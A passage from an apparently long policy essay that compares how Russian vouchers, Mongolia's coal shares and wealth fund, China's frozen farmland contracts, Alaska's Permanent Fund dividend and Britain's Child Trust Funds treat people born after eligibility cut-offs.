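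Ownership became concentrated in other ways too. Managers and workers could buy 51% of their own company on favorable terms, and insiders ended up with about two-thirds of the shares in a typical privatized firm. Managers often bought out the workers later. Many investment funds collapsed or disappeared with the vouchers people had entrusted to them. Some future oligarchs bought vouchers in bulk, but several of the largest oil and metals fortunes came more from the 1995 auctions, in which banks acquired large state holdings cheaply in return for loans to the government.

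The cut-off date affected far fewer people than the sale of vouchers did. About two and a half million Russians were born between September 1992 and the middle of 1994, when the vouchers expired. If a quarter of the recipients sold theirs, some 35 million people did so, fourteen times as many. A child born in 1995 missed a voucher worth perhaps $10. It mattered more to the child whether the parents had put their vouchers into a company that survived, and whether they still owned the shares.

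Chubais defended the program mainly on political grounds. He wanted to take companies away from the ministries quickly enough that a later Communist government could not take them back, and the Communist candidate did come second in the 1996 presidential election. The economists who advised him also defended letting people sell. A poor family could have cash immediately, and a buyer could build up a stake large enough to challenge a bad manager, although insiders' majorities made this hard for outside buyers. These arguments support fast private ownership, but they do little to justify presenting the program as an equal division among citizens.

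### Mongolia's 1,072 shares

Mongolia had its own vouchers in the early 1990s, in two kinds, blue and pink. Tsetsennorov (2026) writes in Sonin.mn's *A chance to bring the 1,072 shares to life* that his father was one of many who traded their vouchers for a sack of flour.

Mongolia's government tried to prevent a repeat when it gave citizens part of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that mines a huge coal deposit in the Gobi Desert. Everyone born by 31 March 2011 would get 536 shares. According to *Altankhuyag* (2011), a post on a blog about the Mongolian economy, this covered 2,796,341 people, who could not sell their shares until coal exports and the share price had stabilized.

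A year later the government doubled the grant and moved the cut-off date. Existing holders received another 536 shares, and babies born between 1 April 2011 and 11 April 2012 received 1,072 at once. Ts. Anandbazar, a member of parliament, set out this history in a December 2022 memorandum, *On giving citizens ownership and oversight of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi shares*. The government valued each share at 933 tögrög, so 1,072 shares were worth about 1 million tögrög. Gogo.mn's *Earnings per Share of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi Stands at MNT 48* explains that the government was trying to keep an election promise of 1.5 million tögrög for everyone. The shares carried no voting rights until trading began.

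Some people took money instead of shares. *MNT 2.4 trillion to be distributed to citizens by HDF* (2011) describes a plan to give about 600,000 elderly and disabled people 1 million tögrög each and let the other 2.2 million citizens choose between cash and shares. The state also paid students' tuition and people's health insurance and counted this against their shares. Anandbazar put the total cost at 461.4 billion tögrög, enough to buy out about 460,000 people completely. The government never paid some of the people who had asked to sell, and it returned their shares in 2015.

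By December 2022 the register listed 2,512,771 citizens, who together owned 18.44% of the company. They held an average of 881 shares each, so the usual figure of 1,072 is too high for many people. The state owned 81.5%, and 486 businesses owned the rest.

### Five dividends

The shares paid no dividend until about eight years after the second grant. The company had planned to sell stock to investors in 2012, but coal prices fell and it lost money until 2017. By September 2026 it had paid five dividends, and Tsetsennorov put the total for a person with 1,072 shares at 918,000 tögrög, or about $270 at the current exchange rate. The payments had grown. MongolBeat's *Mongolia News Summary for December 21, 2024* (2024) gives 104,000 tögrög from 2022 profits and 256,000 from 2023 profits, and Gogo.mn reported a payment of 350,000 that winter.

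People who took the million in 2012 therefore received slightly more than shareholders have since received in dividends, and they received it before years of inflation, though shareholders still own their shares.

Tsetsennorov calls the dividends pot scrapings compared with the 13.2 trillion tögrög in net profit the company has made since its founding. At 918,000 tögrög per 1,072 shares, citizens' 2.2 billion shares would have earned about 1.9 trillion, or 14% of that profit. Citizens own 18% of the company, so they have received most of what they would have if the company had paid out all its profit. The dividends look small mainly because the state owns over four times as many shares.

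### Children without shares

Russia's vouchers expired within two years, while the children born too late to receive them were still too young to understand what a voucher was. In Mongolia, the gap between children born before and after the cut-off date grows with every dividend. A family with a daughter born in March 2012 and a son born in May 2013 has received five dividends for her and none for him.

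Close to a million Mongolians probably have no shares because they were born after the cut-off. Mongolia now has about 3.5 million citizens, and roughly 2.87 million people were on the roll in 2011 or born in the following year. Even if none of those people had died, over 600,000 citizens would have missed the cut-off. The number is probably higher because more than 135,000 shareholders have died, as have many people who had sold their shares. Births of something like 60,000 to 80,000 a year also suggest a higher number. Anandbazar's figures for 2022 imply that about 900,000 living citizens had no shares, but these included people who had sold theirs.

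The oldest people born after the cut-off are 14 and cannot vote until 2030, but their parents can, and politicians have repeatedly proposed including the children. In 2021 four members of parliament suggested giving them shares. Their memorandum, *Measures concerning certain state-owned enterprises*, pointed out that parliament had promised citizens 20% of the company in 2010 but had handed out only 14.75%. The company originally had 15 billion shares, so the missing 5.25% would have provided 1,072 each for about 735,000 people, close to the number born since the cut-off. These shares would have come from the state, so existing shares would not have lost value.

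Anandbazar made a similar proposal a year later, amid public anger over stolen coal. According to a summary of his resolution, he would have used up to 40% of the state's shares. Some would have gone to people born by 31 December 2022 who had no shares, and the rest would have increased everyone's holding. The grant was more generous, but it would still have excluded anyone born after the new cut-off date.

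In December 2023 the Mongolian government drafted a resolution, *On certain measures concerning the shares of Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi*, that would have ended the closed list of shareholders. The draft set aside 34% of the company for citizens in equal amounts, including those born since 2012 or in future, and removed people from the register when they died or gave up their citizenship. People who had sold their shares or exchanged them for tuition or insurance could buy them back at 933 tögrög each until 2028. In its explanatory note, the government said that the constitution's principles required an equal share for every citizen.

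By then the company had 12 billion shares. Dividing 34% of them among 3.5 million people would have given each person about 1,166, so someone who held 1,072 would have gained slightly even with all the children included. Holdings would have fallen below 1,072 only when the population passed 3.8 million. The state would have given up nearly 16% of the company to provide these shares. But existing holders would have kept their shares only for life, unlike holders of the original shares in Alaska.

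In April 2026, however, the government decided that dead holders' shares, and the dividends that had built up on them, should go to their heirs. According to J. Amarsaikhan of the central securities depository, who spoke to the public broadcaster MNB (2026), transfers began on 1 June and have no deadline, and an heir needs a certificate from a notary and a securities account, which people can open online.

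Inheritance will not soon give children born after the cut-off date as many shares as the original holders received. Even if all the shares left by the 135,000 dead holders went to these children, a million of them would get at most about 145 shares each. Most of the shares will probably go to widows, widowers and adult children who already have their own.

### An account for every citizen

The State Great Khural's *Law of Mongolia on National Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2024) includes later-born people in a different way. It set up three funds for mining revenue. The Future Heritage Fund saves royalties for later generations, the Development Fund pays for large projects, and the Accumulation Fund credits money to an account in each citizen's name. People can use their accounts for health care, education and housing, but cannot withdraw cash for other purposes.

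The law sets no cut-off date and has no specific rule for newborns. An account records money "allocated annually to each citizen of Mongolia", which suggests that a baby receives a share from the next allocation but nothing for earlier years. In *Every Citizen in Mongolia Now Has an Accumulation Account*, the Ministry of Labour and Social Protection announced that all 3.5 million citizens had an account, so children born after the 2012 cut-off were included.

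The Accumulation Fund receives the dividends on up to 34% of each state mining company. If the 34% refers to the whole company, the fund could receive the dividends on about 1,166 Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi shares per citizen, slightly more than the 1,072 shares each shareholder owns. A later-born child would therefore receive about half as much from the coal as an older sibling who had both shares and an account. The older sibling could also spend the share dividends freely, and could sell the shares or leave them to heirs.

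So far the accounts have received much less than this. According to Gogo.mn, they held about 135,000 tögrög each in December 2024, when shareholders were due 350,000. *Law on the National Sovereign Wealth Fund and Its Implementation*, by Borgil Surenkhuu, puts the whole Accumulation Fund at 497 billion tögrög that month and cites a projection of 1,002 billion for 2025, which would be about 286,000 per citizen. It is less clear how much the fund held by late 2026. Amar Adiya wrote in Mongolia Weekly that each account is supposed to hold 10 million tögrög, 74 times the 2024 balance.

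Surenkhuu also worried about how officials would manage the money. The Accumulation Fund has no detailed rules on governance or investment, and a ministry runs it. When the government put 500 billion tögrög into the fund in 2024, the money helped finance housing loans, and Surenkhuu thought this set a precedent for more spending in response to public demand. People not yet born depend more on the Future Heritage Fund than on anyone's individual account. That fund was eight times as large as the Accumulation Fund, but it had not made the foreign investments that the law requires.

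### Cash from the copper mine

The accounts could soon lose their largest expected deposit. Oyu Tolgoi, a copper mine that the state owns jointly with the mining company Rio Tinto, is due to pay its first dividend in 2027. The government hopes to collect 3 trillion tögrög, according to MNB's report on a letter from the companies (2026). The 2024 law assigns this money to the Accumulation Fund, but more than 100,000 people signed a petition to have it paid out in cash. Sonin.mn (2026) reported that President Khürelsükh also said every citizen should receive it directly.

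On 3 December 2026 two parliamentary committees backed the cash payment. Shuud.mn's *The law must change before citizens can receive Oyu Tolgoi's dividend* (2026) explains that the payment still needs a one-time law. The petition's figure of 857,000 tögrög each comes from dividing 3 trillion tögrög among 3.5 million people. The central bank expects the payment to add 1 to 1.8 percentage points to inflation, while some economists told the site to expect 3 to 4 points. A presidential election is due on 25 February, and Shuud.mn suspects that the ruling party wants to campaign on the money.

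The table compares the amounts for three children, in tögrög. It assumes that the first child's parents kept all 1,072 shares and that parliament approves the cash payment.

| Year of birth | Coal dividends by September 2026 | Account balance, December 2024 | Oyu Tolgoi cash in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 918,000 | 135,000 | 857,000 |
| 2014 | 0 | 135,000 | 857,000 |
| 2028 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cash would reach the children whom the coal shares left out, but it would not narrow the gap between them and their older siblings, who would get it too. A child born in 2028 would also miss this payment, because it would be made before their birth. That child could receive part of the money if the fund kept it and spread it over many years, but not if the fund credited it all to existing accounts in 2027.

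### Opening the shares to trade

Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi expects to list on the stock exchange in the first half of 2027. Prime Minister N. Uchral wants people to be able to sell, give away and bequeath their shares as they would a house, and hopes to raise the price from 936 to 3,000 tögrög, according to MNB's account of his visit to the mine (2026). The company made a net profit of 1.5 trillion tögrög in the first nine months of 2026. If it paid out all of that, someone with 1,072 shares would receive about 134,000 tögrög.

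Opponents say the rich will buy up the shares, as they did the blue and pink vouchers. Tsetsennorov replies that people now know what a share is, and that nobody needs permission to sell a phone or a house. He has a point, since these shares have paid dividends and a public price would make it harder to cheat sellers. But a family short of money may still sell, and children born later would then have no shares to inherit, as in Russia. Once people can give shares away, though, parents could divide theirs among all their children without waiting for the government.

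The state owns most of the company, so it could still give shares to later-born people after the listing, but doing so would cost it more. At 933 tögrög a share, 1,072 shares for each of a million children would be worth 1 trillion tögrög. At the prime minister's target price, they would be worth 3.2 trillion, slightly more than the government hopes to collect from Oyu Tolgoi in 2027.

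## Chinese farmland contracts that ignore births and deaths

In rural China, a rule similar to Mongolia's cut-off date for dividends determines how much farmland a family has. Villages divided their fields among households in the early 1980s, mostly by the number of people in each. Since 1993 the central government has urged villages not to redivide the land as households grow or shrink, under a slogan that means roughly "no land added for new people, none removed for lost ones".

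The village owns the land, and each household has a contract to farm part of it. A child born after the division can share the family's fields, but the household gets no extra land.

### Dividing the fields by head count

Under the communes that came before household farming, a new baby brought a family more food. According to Yang's *On Building a Land System to Curb Excessive Rural Population Growth*, villages divided 60% or 70% of their grain by number of people, whatever their age, and the rest by work done.

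When villages switched to household farming, they divided the farmland by family size, because all the members owned it together and each had an equal claim. *Land Reform Initiatives in China* (1997) describes how households also had to get a piece of each grade of land, since soil and irrigation varied. Many ended up with several tiny plots scattered around the village.

People born after the first division still had a claim to land. Many villages took back the land of people who had died or left and gave it to newborns and new arrivals. According to a popular saying, villages made a small adjustment every three years and a large one every five. In a large adjustment, the village pooled all its fields and divided them again. Kung and Zhou (1999), in *Land Readjustment in Rural China Today*, objected that people mistook this extreme form for the typical one. Many small adjustments only moved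 a few plots from families that had shrunk to families that had grown.

### The Meitan experiment

Meitan, a remote county in Guizhou province in southwest China, began household farming in 1980. By 1987 about 8% of its farmers were asking for the land to be redivided because of births and deaths. A county official told the Guiyang Evening News (2016) that constant redivision had reduced harvests, cut the land into ever smaller pieces and cost a lot each time. In April 1987 Meitan received approval to try leaving every household's land as it was.

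Officials also wanted the experiment to reduce births. They believed that collective ownership encouraged families to have children, since each baby gave a family a claim to more land. The freeze was meant to last twenty years, according to *Do Secure Land Use Rights Reduce Fertility?* (Kung, 2006).

Suppose two families of four each received 6 mu of land (about one acre) in 1980, or 1.5 mu per person. In the first family, both daughters marry and move away. In the second, both sons bring their wives home, and each couple has two children.

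| Family | People in 1980 | People in 2010 | Land under the freeze | Land per person | Land after a recount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 6 mu | 3 mu | 2 mu |
| Second | 4 | 10 | 6 mu | 0.6 mu | 10 mu |

The two families started out equal, but after thirty years each person in the first has five times as much land as each person in the second. If the sons set up separate households, they must also divide the 6 mu between them, much as heirs divided allotments in the United States.

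### From one county to national policy

In 1993 the central government told villages to give farmers new 30-year contracts when their first contracts, usually for 15 years, expired. It also encouraged the whole country to adopt Meitan's rule. Many farmers did not want it. *Farmers' preferences regarding ownership and land tenure in post-Mao China* (Kung and Liu, 1997) surveyed farmers in eight counties and found that most preferred to keep adjusting land as families changed.

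The Rural Land Contracting Law of 2002 banned villages from redividing all their land during a contract but still allowed limited adjustments between individual households. Provinces put the law into effect at different times from 2003 onward, and redivision became less common as they did, though it did not stop. Chen and Liao (2019), in *Whether to Adjust Contracted Land Should Follow Villagers' Wishes*, found that most places followed the Meitan rule fairly strictly, while some still voted at village meetings to move land between families.

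Villagers complained to Chen and Liao that some people had land but would not farm it, some were too old to farm the land they had, and others wanted to farm but had no land. Families that had kept the same fields since the first division had come to think of them as private property. Some refused to let a ditch or farm road cross their plots, even when it would have benefited the whole village.

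### Whether secure contracts raised investment

A farmer has little reason to improve a field that the village may soon give to someone else. In *Land Adjustment, Tenure Stability and Farmers' Long-Term Investment Incentives*, Xu and Zhang tested this with a household survey from 2001. They looked separately at villages taking land from families that lost members and giving land to families that gained them.

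Removing land greatly reduced long-term investment not tied to a particular plot, which would include machinery, but adding land had no effect on it. Neither changed how much manure farmers used. Supporters of the freeze will find the manure result hard to explain, because manure improves a particular field for years, so a farmer afraid of losing that field should cut manure first. The fall in other investment may have a simpler cause, since a family with less land needs less equipment. Xu and Zhang warned against blaming the whole fall on inefficiency caused by redivision.

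Leight (2013) found much larger losses. She used villages' past redivisions to estimate each household's risk of losing its current plot, and found that a higher risk reduced farm inputs and output by about one standard deviation. Her method assumes that past redivisions affect today's harvest only by making farmers insecure about keeping their land. If redivisions also left a village with smaller and more scattered plots, some of the lost output would be due to that.

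Leight also found that village leaders tended to redivide land where the benefits most exceeded the costs. If so, a national ban would do the most harm in the villages that had the best reasons to redivide. Brandt, Li and colleagues, in *Land Use and Transfer Rights in China*, thought that redivision had probably helped people get land and raised grain output where land was hard to rent. But they judged that in many areas its costs were significant and rising, and that the small reduction in inequality did not make up for them.

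Secure contracts therefore probably raised investment somewhat, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. The gain comes from letting farmers keep the same fields, so a village could have got much of it by leaving occupied plots alone and giving newborns only land that became vacant.

### Whether the freeze lowered births

In Meitan, officials could test whether shares for newcomers encourage births. Kung took two children as the norm in rural China and asked why some Meitan families wanted a third. He found that the reason was a strong preference for sons, which neither secure land rights nor birth-limit policy had curbed.

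A fall in Meitan's birth rate would not have shown that the change in land rules reduced births. The government had been limiting births across the country since about 1980, and after 1987 more and more young people left to work in cities. Either could have lowered the birth rate on its own. A good test would compare Meitan with counties that had the same birth limits and similar access to city jobs but kept redividing their land.

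For an earlier period, researchers have separated the effects of land reform from those of birth limits. Counties introduced household farming in different years, and on a different timetable from the one-child policy. Almond and Li (2018), in *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China*, used these differences to study second births in families whose first child was a girl. Within four years of the land reform, the ratio among these births rose from 1.1 boys per girl to 1.3, and the rise remained after they accounted for the one-child policy. They estimate that land reform led to about a million missing girls between 1978 and 1986, which accounts for roughly half of the rise in the rural sex ratio.

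Almond and Li studied the original move to household farming, when villages still allotted land by headcount, so their results can't show how a freeze affects the number of births. The results support Kung's view that wanting a son strongly influenced decisions about later children. The increase in the share of boys was larger where the reform had raised farm output more, and some parents traveled to provincial capitals for ultrasound scans, so higher incomes may have made sex selection easier.

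Better evidence that a freeze can lower births comes from Ethiopia. Rural families there could also gain land by having more children, but they did not face China's birth limits. *Pronatal Property Rights over Land and Fertility Outcomes* uses census data from before and after the change to compare areas that ended this practice with areas that had not. Where it ended, births fell by about one child per woman over her lifetime. Families in Meitan were already under pressure to have fewer children, and their children could look for work in the cities, so a few tenths of an acre may have mattered less to them.

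### Renting, sharing and leaving

In the example, the second family could rent 4 mu from the first. The second family would then farm 10 mu and the first 2 mu, as they would after a recount, but the larger family would pay rent every year to the smaller one, whose only advantage was that its members were counted at the right time. Kung found that the freeze had created an active rental market in Meitan.

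Contracted land remained very unequally divided in three Guizhou villages under the freeze. Fan, Li and Chen (2012), in *Does "no increase nor reduce" land model take account of justice?*, surveyed every household there in 2010 and calculated a Gini coefficient of 0.52 for land per person, on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same amount) to 1 (one person has everything). Larger households and families that had grown through marriage had less land per person, while families with political influence in the village had more. The survey did not compare these villages with similar ones that had kept redividing land, so it is hard to tell how much of the inequality came from the freeze.

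Many people short of land took jobs elsewhere. Shao Xiazhen, a population researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the Guiyang Evening News that the rule had sped up this movement, especially among families with little land, who needed wages to make up for the shortage.

Redivision might also have kept people on farms, because a family that left could lose its fields. Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Sowing Seeds of Mobility*, found that villages with frequent redivision had fewer people working away from the farm, and that the gap was larger for women. When two reforms strengthened farmers' rights to rent out land, more rural women than men left farming. But Qiu and Luo (2017), in *Does Farmland Adjustment Hold Back the Move to Off-Farm Work?*, found that redivision went with more off-farm work in a survey of 2,704 households in nine provinces, partly because farmers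 with insecure land rights switched to grain, which takes less labor. Chen and colleagues' result is somewhat more convincing because they followed people over time as the law changed.

### Women who married out

Rural Chinese women usually move to their husband's village when they marry. Under the freeze, a bride's share of land stays with her parents' household, and her husband's household gets nothing extra for her. The daughters in the example left 3 mu behind. They might still have had a formal right to land in their parents' village, but it is hard to farm a strip several hours away, or to ask a brother for rent.

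Many villages also revoked married women's membership. In 1985 a village in Inner Mongolia voted to revoke Yang Zhijun's membership because she had married, and took back the farmland it had allocated to her and her daughter. She spent nearly forty years trying to recover her rights. "We don't deserve anything anymore," she said in a 2022 interview quoted in Sixth Tone's *China Enacts Landmark Law to Safeguard Rural Women's Land Rights*.

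The freeze ended the redivisions in which a husband's village might have given a bride land. It did not create the problem, since villages that still redivided their land could also exclude women, as Yang's did. *Membership in Rural Collective Economic Organizations* (Ma and Gao, 2019) studied how 29 pilot areas decided who belonged to a village collective, and found that people with rights in neither village were common.

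### Another thirty years

Some second-round contracts have already expired, and many more will from about 2027. In a 2019 policy document, the Central Committee and State Council decided to extend them by 30 years. This brings the total to 75 years from the start of the first contracts, so a village that divided its land in 1983 might not have to reconsider the division until 2058, when someone born there in 1984 would be 74.

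By January 2026, extension trials covered seven whole provinces and more than 25 million farming households (Zhao, 2026, *China expands rural land contract extension pilot program*). Two months later, the general offices of the Central Committee and the State Council (2026) issued guidelines for province-wide trials across the country. Beijing's municipal agriculture bureau (2026) wants at least 90% of villages with expired contracts in two outlying districts to have started the extension process by mid-2027.

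Under the guidelines, villages are to extend existing contracts household by household rather than start again. A village may move land between a few households only in special cases, such as when a natural disaster has destroyed someone's fields, and only if residents generally want it. Township and county officials must also approve. The guidelines do not list family growth as a reason.

For families in hardship because they have too little land, the guidelines recommend help "other than land": a share of the village's income, help finding work, or a publicly funded job. This could suit a young person who doesn't want to farm, but many farming villages have very little income to share.

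Some land will still become available. When everyone in a household has died, the village must take back the household's fields, and relatives inherit only the income already due. In the example, the first family's 6 mu would return to the village after both parents died, even if their daughters were still alive. The 2019 policy called for contracting such land out again, so the village could give it to the second family. Villages can also distribute newly reclaimed farmland. They may keep a reserve of up to 5% of their land, but they can't add to that reserve.

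### Newborn members and village income

Under a law in force since 1 May 2025, a village collective must accept children born to its members as members. It should "generally" also accept people who join by marriage or adoption (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024). Membership ends at death and does not pass to heirs. The membership list therefore keeps changing, even though the division of land is fixed.

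Members have the right to contract village land and to share in village income and in compensation when the state takes land. A newborn's right to contract land may bring nothing for decades if the village has no land to give out. The right to share in compensation could matter much more near a growing city.

Whether a newborn receives a share of the collective's yearly income depends on the village. The law lets a collective assign each member a portion of the income from its business assets and requires it to pay out distributable income according to those portions, but does not specify how often it must recalculate them. The 2016 policy that introduced these portions encouraged villages not to change them as membership changed, which would extend the Meitan rule from land to income.

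Meitan itself recounted its people for this purpose in 2016. Maoba, a village there, divided its collective assets into 4,138 shares, one for each resident, and planned to pay out half of the income as dividends. One villager, Yuan Mingyong, received a certificate for eight shares that listed all eight members of his family. People born since the land freeze began therefore got an equal share of the village's roads, woods, buildings and money, but not of its farmland. If a ninth person is born into the family, nine people will divide eight shares unless the village recounts and gives the family a ninth.

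Each adult member has one vote on such matters, unlike shareholders in most Alaska Native corporations, so a family with little land has as much say per adult as a family with a lot. But a collective needs the agreement of two-thirds of its members, and children can't vote. Because the law forbids dividing collective property among individuals, a village that now keeps its shares fixed could still vote later to include members born since, without buying anything back.

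The law should make it harder to exclude women. A collective may not cancel a woman's membership when she marries unless she has become a member elsewhere, and prosecutors can sue if a village's decisions about women's membership harm the public interest. Liang reports in *Can a new Chinese law on rural rights finally give women their* that experts considered parts of the law still ambiguous enough for local officials to manipulate. A woman who keeps her membership in her parents' village may still have no land of her own to farm, because the extended contract leaves the fields with her parents' household.

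## Alaska's yearly dividend and accounts opened at birth

Alaska makes a new list of residents each year before it shares out part of its oil wealth, so a baby born there this week can join next year's list. Britain and the United States have instead paid money into accounts for individual newborns. Both designs include children born after the scheme began, but Britain and the United States also set a final birth date for eligibility.

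### The Alaska Permanent Fund and its dividend

The Prudhoe Bay oilfield, the reason Congress had hurried to reach the 1971 Native settlement, also made the state government rich. The state's budget in 1969 was $124 million, and in the 1981 fiscal year it took in $3.7 billion from oil. Alaskans knew the oil would run out, so in 1976 they amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral income into a Permanent Fund. The legislature may spend what the fund earns but not the principal. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund stood at $91.9 billion at the end of its latest fiscal year.

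Since 1982 Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings of its Permanent Fund. To get the 2026 payment, an adult must have lived in Alaska throughout 2025, the qualifying year, and intend to stay. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Eligibility Requirements* also excludes anyone sentenced or imprisoned for a felony during that year.

The statute, as the legal site PocketLaw reproduces it, exempts a child from the residence rules if an eligible person had or adopted the child in the previous two calendar years. A baby born in Alaska on 31 December 2025, the last day of the qualifying year, could therefore receive a full dividend in October 2026, if the parents claim it. An adult who moved there on 2 January 2025 has to wait until October 2027 for a first payment.

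The dividend still has a cut-off date, but a child who misses it loses only one payment. A baby born on 31 December 2021 qualified for the 2022 dividend of $3,284, the largest ever. A baby born the next day did not, and joined the list for 2023. From then on the two children received the same amount each year.

A child needs an eligible adult sponsor to receive Alaska's dividend, so a baby whose parents have just moved to the state may have to wait until they qualify. Many Choctaw and Cherokee children missed the Dawes Rolls because no adult applied for them in time. In Alaska, children whose parent or guardian did not apply for them can claim the missed dividends when they reach adulthood, within a time limit set by state law.

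State law sets a formula for the dividend. Officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. After some deductions, they divide the money by the number of people who qualify. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of the five years, the formula would set aside $2.625 billion, or about $4,100 each for 640,000 people before deductions. Because the formula uses five years of income, one bad year in the markets lowers the dividend without eliminating it. However, the state has not paid the formula amount for a decade.

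### *Zobel v. Williams* and rewards for coming first

Alaska's first dividend plan favored people who had lived there longest. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. Someone with one year of residence would get $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050. Children would get nothing until they turned 18, but their childhood years in Alaska would then count.

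If the plan had survived, the gap would have kept growing. By 2026, a resident since statehood would have had 68 yearly units, compared with 21 for a lifelong Alaskan born in 2006 and one for a new arrival.

Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan 8–1 in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Two of the state's three justifications for the plan could also be used to defend a closed roll.

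One of Alaska's arguments was that residents who expected to split the income equally with a much larger population in twenty years would press for risky investments and quick profits now. A bigger share for long residence would give them a reason to be patient. Chief Justice Burger replied that even if this were true of future years, it could not justify paying people more for the 21 years before the law existed, because nobody can change their past behavior. Alaska's later experience also counts against the argument. The state has paid equal dividends since 1982, its population has grown by more than half, and the fund has grown much faster than the population.

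The state also wanted to reward residents for what they had contributed. Burger held that a state may not distribute benefits on that basis, because it could then also set university fees or taxes by length of residence. He quoted State Representative Randolph, who had pointed out that newcomers built the pipeline that brought in the money. The remaining justification, that larger payments would persuade people to stay, failed for the same reason as the dilution argument.

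The justices disagreed about what was wrong with rewarding early arrivals, and this matters for people born later. Justice O'Connor saw nothing irrational in compensating people for years of hardship, but objected that the plan burdened Americans who moved to Alaska from other states. Her objection would not help a child born in Alaska, who had not moved there from another state. Justice Brennan relied on equality among citizens, and wrote that an 18-year-old native of the state was as much a citizen as a 55-year-old. Burger likewise noted that someone born in Alaska in 1962 would have received $100 less than someone born there in 1960.

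An American state that gave shares of its wealth only to people alive on a certain date would therefore be open to a strong constitutional challenge. The Court left open whether Alaska could have rewarded residence from 1980 onward, although Brennan doubted it. But the ruling concerned a state government and its residents, so it did not stop Congress from keeping the Osage headrights or Native corporations from favoring their original shareholders. An international body dividing the gains from AI would not be subject to the US Constitution.

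### Births, poverty and work

A yearly payment for each child could encourage people to have more children, which is the usual argument for closing a roll. Nishant Yonzan, Laxman Timilsina and Inas Rashad Kelly tested this by comparing Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the dividend. They estimated that births rose by roughly a tenth after the dividend began. Sarah Cowan and Kiara Douds found that larger payments led to more births one and two years later, especially among poorer groups.

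The evidence for some effect on births is fairly good, but the size of the effect is much less certain. Alaska went through an oil boom and then a crash in the 1980s, which no other state quite matched, so some of the rise in births may have had other causes. Parents may also have had children sooner without having more of them overall.

The dividend is small compared with the cost of raising a child. It averaged about $1,450 a year from 2016 to 2026, which would come to about $26,000 over eighteen years. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income couple would spend about $234,000 raising a child born in 2015, excluding college. A dividend that covered most of that cost could have a much larger effect, but no state has tried one.

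Matthew Berman and Random Reamey, at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimated that dividends kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans a year out of poverty. They compared household incomes with and without the payments and assumed that people would have earned the same without the dividend, so they may have overstated the effect a little. Official poverty statistics understate it, because the Census Bureau does not ask about the income of children under 15 in its surveys and so misses their dividends.

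Paying the dividend to children as well as adults makes a large difference to some households. In a case Fortune (2025) described, a mother of two sons faced a $2,600 bill. The family's three dividends of $1,000 each covered it, but she would have been $1,600 short if only adults had been paid.

The dividend does not seem to have led many people to stop working. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with another weighted blend of states, using employment data up to 2014, and found no change in the share of Alaskans with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about 17%. Some people probably cut their hours, while shops and restaurants hired more staff when residents spent their dividends. Both effects depend on the payment being a modest supplement. A dividend large enough to live on might lead many more people to stop working, though this would matter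 less if AI were already doing most of the work.

### A dividend that nobody owns

In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, which cut each person's payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. A state senator and two former senators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled for the governor. It held that the formula alone does not bind the state, so the dividend needs an appropriation every year, like any other program. The legislature has set the amount in budget negotiations since 2017, according to the Petersburg Pilot's *PFD plus energy rebate confirmed at $1,702, direct deposits on Oct. 3* (2024).

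| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | – |
| 2016 | $1,022 | – |
| 2017 | $1,100 | – |
| 2018 | $1,600 | – |
| 2019 | $1,606 | – |
| 2020 | $992 | – |
| 2021 | $1,114 | – |
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest in the state's history after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. Brad Keithley, who campaigns against cuts to the dividend, calculated that the formula would also have produced about $3,900 in 2026. In *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026), he estimated the total difference at about $1.8 billion.

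A cut of $2,700 a person costs a family of four $10,800, whatever it earns. That is 27% of a $40,000 income but under 3% of a $400,000 income. Berman has called the cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Large families also lose the most, because every child loses as much as an adult does.

Legislators who support the cuts can reply that the money pays for schools and other services, which also benefit people born later. The fund sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest fiscal year, about two-thirds of the revenue the legislature could spend freely. Paying the dividend under the full formula would use around two-thirds of a transfer that size. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so it would need a new tax or much lower spending to cover the loss.

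Nearly every voter receives the dividend, but this has not been enough to protect it. A share that people own would be much safer. Under *Hodel v. Irving*, the government had to compensate heirs for taking even an interest that earned pennies a year, whereas Alaska's legislature can withhold $2,700 from each resident in an ordinary budget.

But ownership would have protected only the people who held shares. If Alaska had divided the fund among 600,000 recipients in 2026, each would have received about $153,000. At a 5% return, that would yield $7,650 a year, more than six times the dividend, and no governor could have vetoed it. However, the state would have lost most of its revenue, and holders who left Alaska could have taken their shares with them. A baby born the following week would have had no share. About 9,000 babies are born in Alaska each year, so giving each of them the same $153,000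 would cost nearly $1.4 billion a year.

An amendment to the state constitution could guarantee the dividend to all residents, including those born later, without creating individual shares. It would also prevent the legislature from cutting the dividend in a year when the fund did badly or the state had an emergency, which may explain some of the reluctance to pass one.

### Britain's Child Trust Funds

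In 2005 Tony Blair's Labour government in Britain introduced Child Trust Funds, tax-free accounts meant to give children born on or after 1 September 2002 property of their own from birth. Most children received about £250, and those in low-income families received about £500. The government planned another payment when each child turned seven. Relatives and friends could add money, and the child could take over managing the account at 16 but could not withdraw anything until 18.

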